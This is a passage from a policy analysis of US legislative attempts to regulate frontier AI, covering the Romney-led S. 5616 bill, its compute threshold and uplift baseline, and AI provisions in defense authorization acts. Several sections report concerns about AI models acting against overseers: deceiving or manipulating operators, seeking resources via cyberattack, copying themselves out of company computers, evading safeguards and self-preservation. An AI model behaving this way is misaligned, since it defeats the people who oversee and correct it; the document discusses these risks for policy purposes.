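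Because of delays, each of these disputes did more harm to the bills' chances. The Commerce Committee pulled the Safety Institute bill from a markup scheduled for May, according to DLA Piper (2024), and postponed the session more than once. Cruz also filed dozens of amendments, which threatened to use up hours of other senators' time. By the time the committee voted, it was an election year with the August recess about to begin, and passage was already unlikely, according to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). Romney had predicted in June that his own proposal would probably not pass that year either, because Congress moves "as slow as molasses".

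The election then removed much of the incentive to compromise. Axios (2024) reported on November 12 that 24 legislative days remained. Republicans had won the Senate and were on course to win the House, so they could wait and write the rules themselves. Democrats were more concerned with confirming Biden's judicial nominees. Axios (2024) reported in December that Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson had worked on a deal to attach a package of AI measures to must-pass legislation, but that it fell through.

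Cruz's opposition and the lack of time together seem to have stopped the Safety Institute bill. It had enough Republican support that Schumer might have found 60 votes for it if he had had several free weeks. With so little time left, he needed a package that almost nobody would resist, and Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans kept the bill out of must-pass legislation. Cruz was also about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, so waiting would strengthen his position. The defense act that passed on December 18 directed defense agencies to start pilot programs and adopt more AI, but did not substantially regulate its use, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024).

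## The Romney group's framework and bill on extreme AI risks

On April 16, 2024, a month before the Senate working group published its roadmap, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the group's four members a letter and a short framework for regulating the most advanced AI models. The letter, published by Senator Reed's office, listed disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs among the problems Congress should consider. They argued that any comprehensive law should also guard against catastrophic biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, and they limited their framework to those four. Romney hoped the framework would be a "starting point for discussion", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office. The senators asked for comments by May 17.

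### A license before release

The framework would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. A model would also have to be either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators described such models as "still yet to be developed".

Oversight would begin with companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI. They would report big purchases or heavy use to a federal overseer and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. A developer would notify the overseer before training a frontier model, and would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from leaks and theft.

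The developer would need a license before releasing the model. The overseer would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, and would grant licenses in tiers. A developer could release a low-risk model as open source, which lets anyone download and modify it, but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. The tiers matter because a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

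The senators had not decided who the overseer should be, but they suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. The overseer would need AI scientists and engineers, along with weapons and cybersecurity specialists whom other agencies could lend.

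Most of this resembles the testimony Jeff Alstott of RAND gave to a subcommittee led by Maggie Hassan and Romney in September 2023. Alstott had proposed the same compute threshold, reports on large computing clusters, customer checks and a safety assessment before release. The senators left out his assessments before and during training and asked only for notice. They also dropped the Department of Homeland Security from his list of possible overseers. Romney had questioned giving the department the job at the hearing because it already had "so much on their plate", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript.

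### Objections from industry and others

Roll Call reported that IBM, which opposed any licensing, sent as many as 100 executives to Washington in early June 2024 to meet lawmakers about AI legislation.

Other critics asked who would enforce the rules. Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, said in PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say* that Commerce and its standards agency, NIST, were not oversight bodies and would need new powers from Congress. He called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and intelligence agencies. He preferred giving the job to Homeland Security's existing office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

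Jon Clay, a vice president at the cybersecurity company Trend Micro, warned that other countries would keep developing AI if the United States restricted itself. He made an exception for advances that pose "a material threat to humanity or U.S. critical infrastructure", close to what the senators wanted to regulate. He disagreed with them mainly about timing, because he thought the threat in 2024 came mostly from phishing, deepfakes and misinformation.

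AdvaMed, the trade association for manufacturers of medical imaging equipment, endorsed the framework in *Proposed Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (2024). It asked the senators to keep the framework limited to frontier models, because its members had long used other kinds of AI in their products. Endorsing the framework put no burden on these companies, since the duties would fall on others, but they might have opposed a broader proposal.

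### From framework to bill

Romney introduced the resulting bill, S. 5616, on December 19, 2024, the day after that year's defense act passed. Reed, Moran, King and Hassan cosponsored it. Moran said the senators had received feedback from across the technology industry, the government and other groups, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office.

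The table compares the framework with the text of the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Models | More than 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or meant for certain sensitive fields | Much the same, but US users must have access |
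| Changes to the threshold | Regular reevaluation | Commerce recommends changes at least every two years; Congress decides |
| Hardware | Sellers and renters report large purchases or use and vet customers | Sellers of advanced chips and cloud companies vet foreign customers; owners of the largest data centers report them |
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice |
| Before release | Developer needs a license | Developer tests the model and notifies Commerce, which may review it and prohibit release |
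| Limits on release | Tiers, from open source to vetted customers | None short of prohibition |
| Overseer | Four options | A new office in Commerce |
| Penalties | None specified | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison |

The biggest change was that the bill dropped the framework's license requirement. A developer could release its model if officials took no action, instead of needing their approval first.

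Romney also changed how he described the danger. In April he had spoken of enormous risks to "national security and our humanity at large". His December statement began almost identically but mentioned only national security. Donald Trump had won the presidential election the month before, and Romney said he hoped the bill would inform the incoming administration as well as Congress. The new wording, like the promise of American dominance in the bill's title, would have suited the incoming administration.

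### Where finding 5 came from

S. 5616 begins with five findings. The fifth states that senators heard at the September 2023 hearing that advanced AI could help create extreme national security risks and that the government might lack the authority to respond. The April letter contains nearly the same sentence, with a footnote to Alstott's testimony. Alstott had told the subcommittee that no agency clearly had authority over the most dangerous models.

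The finding is accurate about Alstott but omits that Dewey Murdick, at the same hearing, doubted that chatbots would make biological weapons much easier to develop. The third finding, which also draws on the 2023 hearings, lists institutions that had warned about AI and weapons. According to the letter's footnotes, the list includes the Energy Department and Argonne National Laboratory because of testimony by David Turk and Rick Stevens.

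The letter also cited research selectively. It included a 2023 RAND report on chatbots and biological attacks but omitted RAND's final results, which were published three months before the letter and found no measurable change in risk. None of this shows that the senators were wrong to worry, especially since they were writing about future models. But the findings establish only that credible people had given warnings, not how much AI would add to an attacker's abilities, which the senators left to the new office to measure.

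### The office and its powers

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would run it. Eight other government bodies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more.

The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and pay scales. At the 2023 hearing, Gregory Allen had described a staffing problem that this might help solve. He recalled that the Pentagon AI center where he had worked received military staff who "may or may not have had" any prior knowledge of AI. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) describes the 50 as the team that would review models, but the bill uses that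 number only as a cap on these special hires.

The under secretary would have a year from enactment to issue standards for customer checks and red-teaming, and to design an evaluation. The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test" because each developer would run it on its own model and send in the results. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would develop or identify standards for protecting models from theft. The AI Safety Institute could advise developers but would not have to. Even if Congress had passed the bill at once, the main rules might not have existed until the end of 2025, which was already within the period Dario Amodei had told senators to prepare for.

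A developer that wanted to release a covered model would run the evaluation and notify Commerce of the results. The under secretary could then open a review, which the office would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. The office could ask the developer for more material, and it would use a standard rubric to judge whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. If the under secretary found "insufficiently mitigated" weapons or cyber risks to national security, the office could prohibit the release, but it would have to explain why.

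The developer could then request a second review, which the office would have to conduct within another 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the commerce secretary, who would have 90 days to decide. Going through all three stages might take more than nine months.

The fines of up to $1 million a day would apply to any violation, including a data center owner's failure to report a facility's location. The prison term would apply only to someone who knowingly released a model that the office had prohibited.

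The bill authorized $50 million for the office, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. At the 2023 hearing, Murdick had warned against giving a new organization a large budget all at once, or giving it a little money and then forgetting about it. He recommended starting with a clear mission and expanding in stages. A small office with a list of five risks fits the first part of that advice, but the bill had no plan for expanding the office in stages.

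### How much added risk is too much

The bill would have written a version of uplift into law. It would have required the under secretary to establish a "baseline risk", a measure of a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without using a covered model. The evaluation would then have assessed whether a model's outputs increased the risk above that baseline.

Suppose a company uses 3×10^26 operations to train a general-purpose chatbot for American customers. A data center just large enough for the bill's reporting rule, running at 10^20 operations a second, would need about 35 days to do this. The model is well over the threshold, so the company has to evaluate it before release. Suppose also that the evaluation gives people without scientific training a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. The following results are invented:

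| What volunteers could use | Volunteers | Successes | Success rate | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No covered model | 300 | 12 | 4% | |
| The new model without safeguards | 300 | 30 | 10% | 6 percentage points |
| The new model with safeguards | 300 | 15 | 5% | 1 percentage point |

The baseline chance of success is 4 percent. The model raises it to 10 percent without safeguards and to 5 percent with them.

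The bill does not determine whether the company may release the safer version, because it sets no limit on added risk. An official who tolerated no increase would prohibit the release, while one who accepted any increase short of a doubling would allow it, and either could claim to be following the law. The clause on prohibiting a release does not mention the baseline, so the office's rubric would have to connect the measured increase to the decision.

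Small increases are also hard to measure. With 300 volunteers in each group, the difference between 12 and 15 successes (4 and 5 percent) could easily be chance. An evaluator would need about 6,700 volunteers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true increase of that size at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting an increase from 4 to 10 percent would take about 280 in each group. The 2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. Officials would therefore often have to rely on judgment about small increases, even though such increases could matter a great deal for a pandemic weapon.

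The baseline also depends on whose ability the office measures. The bill refers to "a person", who might be a beginner or a trained microbiologist. Either could use books, the internet and any AI model below the threshold. If smaller models alone raised the volunteers' success rate to 8 percent, the chatbot without safeguards would add only two percentage points, even though it would be just as capable as before.

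Models above the threshold would not count toward the baseline, even after the office had let companies release them. A company therefore could not defend its chatbot by showing that a rival's covered model was just as helpful to an attacker. This exclusion would stop companies from adding risk in small steps, each of which looked minor compared with the last.

The bill follows the approach Romney favored in 2023 of putting someone in charge. It leaves the evaluation, baseline and rubric to the under secretary. If Congress had set a numerical standard in 2024, it would have had little evidence for it. But a company would have to pay for a huge training run without knowing what result would pass, at least until the office had built a record of decisions. The bill would also give an official a lot of discretion. At the same hearing, Republican James Lankford said the idea of "bureaucratic flexibility"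 made the hair on the back of his neck stand up.

### A model the bill would miss

Suppose a laboratory uses 10^24 operations to train a model solely on genetic sequences. Executive Order 14110 would have covered the model, because the order's threshold for models of that kind was 10^23. S. 5616 would not, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times what this one used. The bill specifically mentions models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", but that wording would matter only for a specialized model trained with as much computing power as the largest chatbots.

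The framework and the bill both cite the danger of biological weapons as one reason for oversight, yet they exempt most specialized biological models. Jassi Pannu later told a House subcommittee that such models worried her more than chatbots did.

The threshold would become less suitable for general-purpose models too. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to the senators, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If that pace continued for two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many, 1.25×10^25, and avoid the law.

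MIRI therefore wanted the overseer to be able to change the number quickly. Under the bill, Commerce could only recommend a change, and Congress would have to pass another law to make it. MIRI hoped that rules would eventually depend on what a model can do, but acknowledged that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after it is trained.

If read literally, the requirement that US users have access to the model could exclude models that developers have not yet released, which would defeat the purpose of testing them before release. Commerce would presumably have applied the rule to any model that a company planned to offer in the United States. This would cover foreign developers with American customers, which partly answers the fear that the rule would handicap only American companies, though penalties would be harder to enforce abroad.

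### The "presumption of approval"

In their press release, the sponsors promised a "presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment". The bill does not contain this phrase, but it favors the developer by default, because reviews are optional and the office has to find a problem before it can prohibit anything.

The bill is less clear about whether a developer must wait for the office to finish its review. The developer must evaluate the model and notify Commerce, but the bill does not expressly require it to delay release during the review. The 90-day limit applies to the office, and the ban on release applies only to a model "that has been prohibited". A company could therefore argue that it had obeyed the law even if it released a model the day after submitting its results.

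The sponsors probably did not intend this. They called the process a "pre-deployment review", and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office 90 days. Commerce could have tried to close the gap by writing regulations on timing, which the bill would let it do. But the next administration could remove a waiting period more easily if it existed only in regulations, and with an open-source model, the wait provides most of the protection. If the company in the example released its chatbot without safeguards as open source on Tuesday, Commerce could not retrieve the copies by prohibiting the model three months later.

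The bill also has no exception for government customers. It defines deployment as giving anyone outside the company access to the model, which would include a sale to the Pentagon. Reese's complaint about an extra layer of approval for the military therefore still applied, although the bill had addressed his point that Commerce lacked authority.

### Why the bill left out loss of control

Under the bill, the under secretary "may not require" developers to test for risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber ones as part of the evaluation. A similar clause limits the red-teaming standards. Commerce therefore could not have used the office to make companies test for bias or misinformation, a limit that might have reassured Republicans such as Ted Cruz. It also could not have required general tests of whether a model deceives its overseers or resists their control.

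MIRI had objected to this omission in its response to the framework, dated May 17, the last day for comments. It called the framework "an excellent first step" but asked the senators to require tests for what it called risks from model autonomy. Its examples, none of which requires a malicious user, were a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, tries to copy itself out of the company's computers, or manipulates its operators to pursue its own goals.

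When a developer should run the tests depends on whether the risk is misuse or a model acting on its own. A terrorist usually can't misuse a model without access to it, so for most misuse it makes sense to test just before release, with security measures to prevent theft. A model that acts on its own could do harm during training or while employees are testing it. MIRI wanted evaluations from the training stage onward, and cybersecurity standards that would keep models from escaping as well as keep thieves out.

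MIRI also asked for outside audits, because AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework". It warned that people with a copy of a model can quickly and cheaply undo its safety training, so evaluators should treat an open-source model as though it had received none. In the earlier example, if the safeguards consisted only of safety training, evaluators would judge an open-source release by the 10 percent result.

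The bill did not adopt the request for autonomy tests, and it left the evaluations to developers. Its cyber provisions might have covered part of the problem, since a model that hacks computers on its own is a cyber risk. But the bill measures baseline risk by what a person can do without a model, which is an awkward standard for a danger with no human attacker. The bill would also have required the office to study "unforeseen challenges" every two years and report to Congress. The office could have discussed loss of control in those reports, but they would not have required developers to do anything.

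Supporters sometimes described the bill more broadly. MacKenzie wrote in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that it would guard against both "misuse and misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the bill's limits on required testing leave out most of that danger. Hassan, one of the sponsors, had raised both concerns in 2023, when she said she was working on a plan to support research into AI that criminals could not easily abuse and that "cannot easily behave in unexpected ways".

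The senators had a reasonable defense. They wrote in April that their framework would be "in addition to, not at the exclusion of", proposals on other risks. The bill's limits on testing are consistent with this, because they restrict one office and Congress could still have another agency test for loss of control. A senator could also sensibly require the more developed tests first, and MIRI conceded that tests for loss of control were immature. To test for misuse, evaluators can ask experts which actions are most dangerous and see whether a person with the model can carry them out. To test for autonomy, they need to know everything the model might do, which MIRI thought would probably require significant new research.

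MIRI answered that the difficulty is a reason to begin the research early. Relying on other proposals was also a practical problem, since none of the broader bills before the same Congress became law. If S. 5616 had passed alone, the government would have had an office with AI specialists and the power to stop a release, but that office could not have required a test for loss of control, even if its own staff were convinced it was necessary.

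### The bill's end

S. 5616 contained the strongest kind of provision, a binding duty on developers with a power to block release. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Romney introduced it, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no further action, and the bill died on January 3, 2025, without a committee vote.

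The sponsors can hardly have expected the bill to pass. The Center for AI Policy, which strongly supported it, acknowledged the day after its introduction that it came too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025. Romney was also about to retire from the Senate. Hassan had mentioned this at the start of the September 2023 hearing, so the group had long known that someone else would have to continue the work.

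Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all remained in the Senate, but none of them appears to have reintroduced the bill in the 119th Congress. In February 2026 Todd Young and Maria Cantwell revived a milder proposal, their 2024 bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The institute was by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and under the bill it would still develop only voluntary standards.

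## AI provisions in the annual defense authorization acts

The Romney bill died without a vote, but Congress passes some law on AI nearly every year through the defense authorization act. Basumallik and colleagues counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. Most of them govern how the Pentagon buys, tests and protects the AI it uses. They have little to do with the danger that a model could help an outsider make a CBRN weapon, and they affect AI companies mainly as Pentagon contractors.

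### Two forerunners

Congress had used defense authorization acts to address related subjects before it turned to frontier models. The fiscal 2022 act created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Senator Todd Young chairs the commission, and its members include other sitting members of Congress. It can recommend laws but cannot make rules.

In its main report, published in April 2025, the commission warned that China was overtaking the United States in biotechnology and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. It treated AI largely as an opportunity. Models that design proteins or predict what a gene does need large, consistent sets of biological data, so the commission wanted the government to set standards for such data and make more of it available to researchers. Its call for better oversight of synthetic DNA helped inspire the Cotton-Klobuchar screening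 bill. The two aims conflict slightly, because data that helps a model design medicines may also help it design pathogens.

The fiscal 2023 act included the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, sponsored by Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. It directed the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk, over the next 30 years, of events that could set back human civilization, and to plan for them. These included pandemics, nuclear war and threats from emerging technologies. The resulting assessment, which RAND published in October 2024, treated AI as one of six hazards, along with pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets.

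This provision mandated a study and bound only the two agencies. But it became law within a year of its introduction, whereas the Markey-Budd bills, which called for a narrower study, never left committee on their own.

### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Basumallik and colleagues single out five of its AI provisions:

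| Section | What it requires | Who must act | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Written notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its review rules for an autonomous weapon | Pentagon | Within 30 days of each waiver |
| 1513 | Security standards for AI contractors | Pentagon, then its contractors | Progress report by June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | A standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses | Pentagon | Framework by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 |
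| 1534 | Isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI | Pentagon | Briefing to Congress by August 1, 2026 |
| 1535 | A committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI | Pentagon | Report by January 31, 2027 |

None of the AI provisions in the FY2026 act appears to be about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes 34 provisions, and none of the descriptions mentions these weapons. A summary can miss a passing reference, but it probably wouldn't miss the main purpose of a section. The dangers it mentions include hackers, tampered data, counterfeit parts and AI products from hostile countries. One section bars the Pentagon from using systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek unless the secretary grants a waiver.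 Another directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

#### The steering committee

Section 1535 leaves the most room for weapons risk. It creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When negotiators released the compromise text that December, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) led with the plan for this panel. Its report to Congress must include:

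- a policy for evaluating and adopting advanced AI, including AGI, and for reducing its risks
- a forecast of the technologies that could lead to AGI
- an analysis of how such systems would affect military operations
- a strategy to keep people making the appropriate decisions and to prevent misuse
- an assessment of what adversaries may do with advanced AI, the threats this creates, and options for countering them

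Either of the last two items would cover a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack. But Congress did not ask specifically about CBRN uplift, so the committee could also meet these requirements by writing about Chinese drones and the security of military networks, which are closer to its members' usual work.

The act also gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who could produce an acceptable report and leave the harder disagreements for later. As of June 30, 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April 1 deadline, though the act did not require an announcement.

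Individual members of Congress can make up for some of this. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to request a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. His letter suggested that it focus on AI competition with China. The committee will continue for eleven months after its report is due but does not have to produce anything further, so pressure like this may determine whether anyone acts on the findings.

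#### The assessment of models

Under section 1533, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads a team that will write standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the Pentagon's use of the model, but the act does not define that risk. The Romney bill would instead have measured what anyone might do with a model after its release. A chatbot that drafts supply requests would probably count as low-risk under section 1533, even if it could guide someone through making a toxin.

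The mandatory assessments cover only "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and exclude systems used solely for research, development or testing. Suppose that 40 scientists at a military laboratory use a model to predict how changes to a virus would affect its ability to infect people. The model would be exempt because it has too few users and because it serves only research, even though it has more bearing on biological weapons than most of the office software the team will have to assess. Basumallik and colleagues argue more generally that the exclusions may cover the department's most advanced and consequential systems.

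The schedule is also slow. The framework is due almost 18 months after Trump signed the act, and the first assessments could take until January 2028. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could adopt the newest models quickly. The Pentagon may therefore buy several generations of models before it has to assess any of them.

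#### Security rules for contractors

Section 1513 has the most direct effect on private companies. The Pentagon must work with industry and universities to write physical security and cybersecurity standards for AI, covering dangers such as disloyal employees, tampering, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. It must then change its contracting rules, or do something similar, so that the standards apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

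These standards could reduce weapons risk by making it harder for a foreign government or terrorist group to steal a powerful model and run it without the developer's safeguards. The Romney bill also included security standards for this reason. But section 1513 is meant to protect the Pentagon, and its standards would not require a company to check whether its model could help with a weapon. A developer could also avoid the standards by not doing business with the military.

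Congress told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Hegseth had already indicated a preference for speed in a strategy memo on January 9, 2026, writing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Basumallik and colleagues expect that Congress will have to press the department to take the security benefits seriously.

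#### Biological data

Section 245 takes up the biotechnology commission's interest in data and concerns making biological data from military-funded research usable for AI. It is the only AI provision in the act that is directly about biology. Its purpose is to advance the technology, and it doesn't limit what developers may train or release.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees wrote their fiscal 2027 bills in June 2026. The House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee by 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Congress was more partisan than a year earlier, when the committees had voted 55 to 2 and 26 to 1. The full House rejected the first plan for debating the bill, then adopted a second one by three votes. The second plan also attached a voter eligibility bill to the defense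 act.

Both drafts continue in the direction of the 2026 act on AI, and both cover autonomous weapons. The House draft would require procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack that involves AI. The Senate draft has much more detailed rules on autonomous weapons and would also ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Basumallik and colleagues also list provisions on using AI agents at scale, keeping competition in AI purchasing, and reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. They mention no provision in either draft on AI helping outsiders make CBRN weapons.

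Outside pressure has also focused on the military's own conduct. In October the Center for American Progress asked for provisions to ensure that the Pentagon respects safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops military AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Some senators instead tried to use the bill to exempt AI from antitrust law, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

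Senate leaders tried again after a vote to begin debate failed on July 14, and LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists a second motion to take up the bill on July 27. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke still had only the Senate committee's text to compare with the House's, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own version.

A late finish would not be unusual. Since fiscal 1977, defense acts have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, which starts on October 1, and the 2026 act took 78 days. But this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If negotiators have to settle hundreds of differences in a few weeks, a contested AI provision will be easy to drop. Negotiators dropped a provision to override state AI laws shortly before the 2026 act passed.

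### Harrigan's proposal to rank advanced AI by what it can do

In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the most direct link between the defense act and CBRN capabilities. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer a new program to prepare for AGI.

The officer would have to define "tiers" of AGI based on the capabilities that matter most for national security. CBRN capabilities come first in the list, followed by cyberattacks, model autonomy, strategic deception, military research, and research that produces more powerful AI. The Pentagon would use the tiers to decide what intelligence to collect and what to buy, and to shape national strategy. The amendment's definition of AGI also refers to systems that equal or surpass human experts in many fields, including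 CBRN applications.

This provision differs from the Romney bill in two ways. It describes models by what they can do, so it needs no compute threshold and could cover a small biological model as well as a large chatbot. It also lists both misuse and loss of control, whereas the Romney bill would have barred its proposed office from requiring tests for anything beyond CBRN and cyber risks. A broad list is easier to accept when it exposes no company to a fine or a delayed release.

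The program would run exercises on AI crises and plan responses to them, including how the Pentagon would coordinate with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. It would also study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a single secure project. To address the shortage of expertise, which section 1535 did not do, Harrigan proposed that at least half of the program's technical staff have graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and that some spend 90 days or more working at leading laboratories.

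The amendment would have the officer develop a way to keep the most dangerous AI systems from spreading and review how the Energy Department handles "Restricted Data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. Such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private researcher with no government contract. If Congress applied the same principle to AI, a company might need clearance to discuss its own model. The amendment would require only a review of this practice, and applying a similar rule to private developers would presumably take another law.

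The amendment currently places duties only on the Pentagon. The officer would review AI companies' safety frameworks, but the amendment gives no one the power to make a company hand over test results.

A similar idea had been circulating in the Senate since at least March. *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), from With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, lists a proposal to make the same officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. It also lists a proposal to add China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on that country.

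Harrigan had won five amendments in committee before he filed the AGI amendment. The ones he described publicly concerned repair rights, a small nuclear reactor for the Pacific, Chinese optical fiber and ammunition for allies, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The House allowed 320 amendments for the floor debate in July. It is unclear whether the AGI amendment was one of them or whether the House adopted it, so it counts here only as a proposal.

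The same uncertainty applies to two amendments from Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, that dealt only with loss of control. The first, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would express the sense of Congress that the government should work with frontier AI companies on research into controlling systems that might develop self-preservation, self-replication or goals of their own. This statement would be nonbinding and weaker than Harrigan's list of orders to the Pentagon. The second, which the committee published under the same title, would expand a definition in the bill to include AI that could cause a widespread loss of human control.

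### Gillibrand's reporting duty for contractors

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on June 2, 2026, with no cosponsors at the time. Much of the bill would restrict the Pentagon, including its use of AI in nuclear targeting, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Another part would place a duty on AI companies by requiring the Pentagon to put a reporting clause in its contracts with suppliers of frontier models.

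The bill would require contractors to report "materially concerning model behavior" that they had not already disclosed to the Pentagon. Examples include capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, greater cyberattack capability, deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized action by the model. The list omits radiological and nuclear weapons, but the bill also covers any other behavior that poses a significant risk to national security.

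A company that sells the Pentagon a model for analyzing documents might find, while testing a newer model, that the newer one can correct the mistakes that usually stop beginners from growing a virus. The company would have to report this within seven days if the Pentagon's guidance listed such a capability, or if a reasonable person would consider it important. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the two Armed Services Committees. If the newer model had also tried to copy itself out of the company's computers, the company would have to report that within 72 hours.

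The clause covers incidents involving any AI model "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided by the contractor", so a company might have to report an incident involving a newer model it had never offered to the military. This scope is wider than anything in the fiscal 2026 act or the Markey-Budd bills. Since several leading developers want military business, a rule written for contractors could give the government information about much of frontier AI.

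But a company would have to report only what it discovers, and the bill does not require it to look. A developer that ran no biological tests would have nothing to report about biological weapons. The bill also does not define how much capability is too much. The Pentagon would have to explain that in guidance within 90 days of enactment, and it would have the same difficulty measuring small increases that the Romney bill left to its new office.

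A report under the bill would go to the Pentagon's contracting, technology and cyber officials and to the National Security Agency's AI security center, but it would not stop a release. The bill does not require the Pentagon to inform the health or homeland security departments, which would have to prepare for a biological attack, although the defense secretary could choose to. The bill sets no fines, so enforcement would depend on the contract.

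Gillibrand sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its defense bill behind closed doors eight days after she introduced S. 4656. The incident-reporting provisions in the 2027 drafts are on a similar subject, but Basumallik and colleagues describe them as covering reporting within the department. It is unclear whether they came from her bill or would make companies disclose weapons capabilities.

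### The Nunn-Lugar precedent

Supporters of using the defense act for AI can point to a past success in reducing weapons risk. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, wanted to pay for securing and dismantling its weapons before they could be stolen or sold. The Nunn-Lugar program destroyed missiles and warhead launchers, eliminated chemical weapons, and secured laboratories that held dangerous pathogens. Basumallik and colleagues note that its sponsors first proposed it as an amendment to the defense act and that later defense acts expanded it.

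The Armed Services Committees already oversee nuclear forces and defenses against chemical and biological attack, so a sponsor does not have to persuade their members that such weapons are their concern. The committees also control a budget that can fund a new program.

The Nunn-Lugar program is a weaker precedent for regulating AI companies than it looks. The idea failed to get into the defense act in 1991, and Congress passed it that November as part of a bill on an arms control treaty. The program spent Pentagon money on securing and dismantling weapons that governments held, with those governments' consent. Frontier models belong to private companies, which have commercial reasons to release them. A closer equivalent to Nunn-Lugar would be a program that paid for biosecurity research or helped AI developers protect their models from theft, and the Armed Services Committees could probably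 write one without much trouble.

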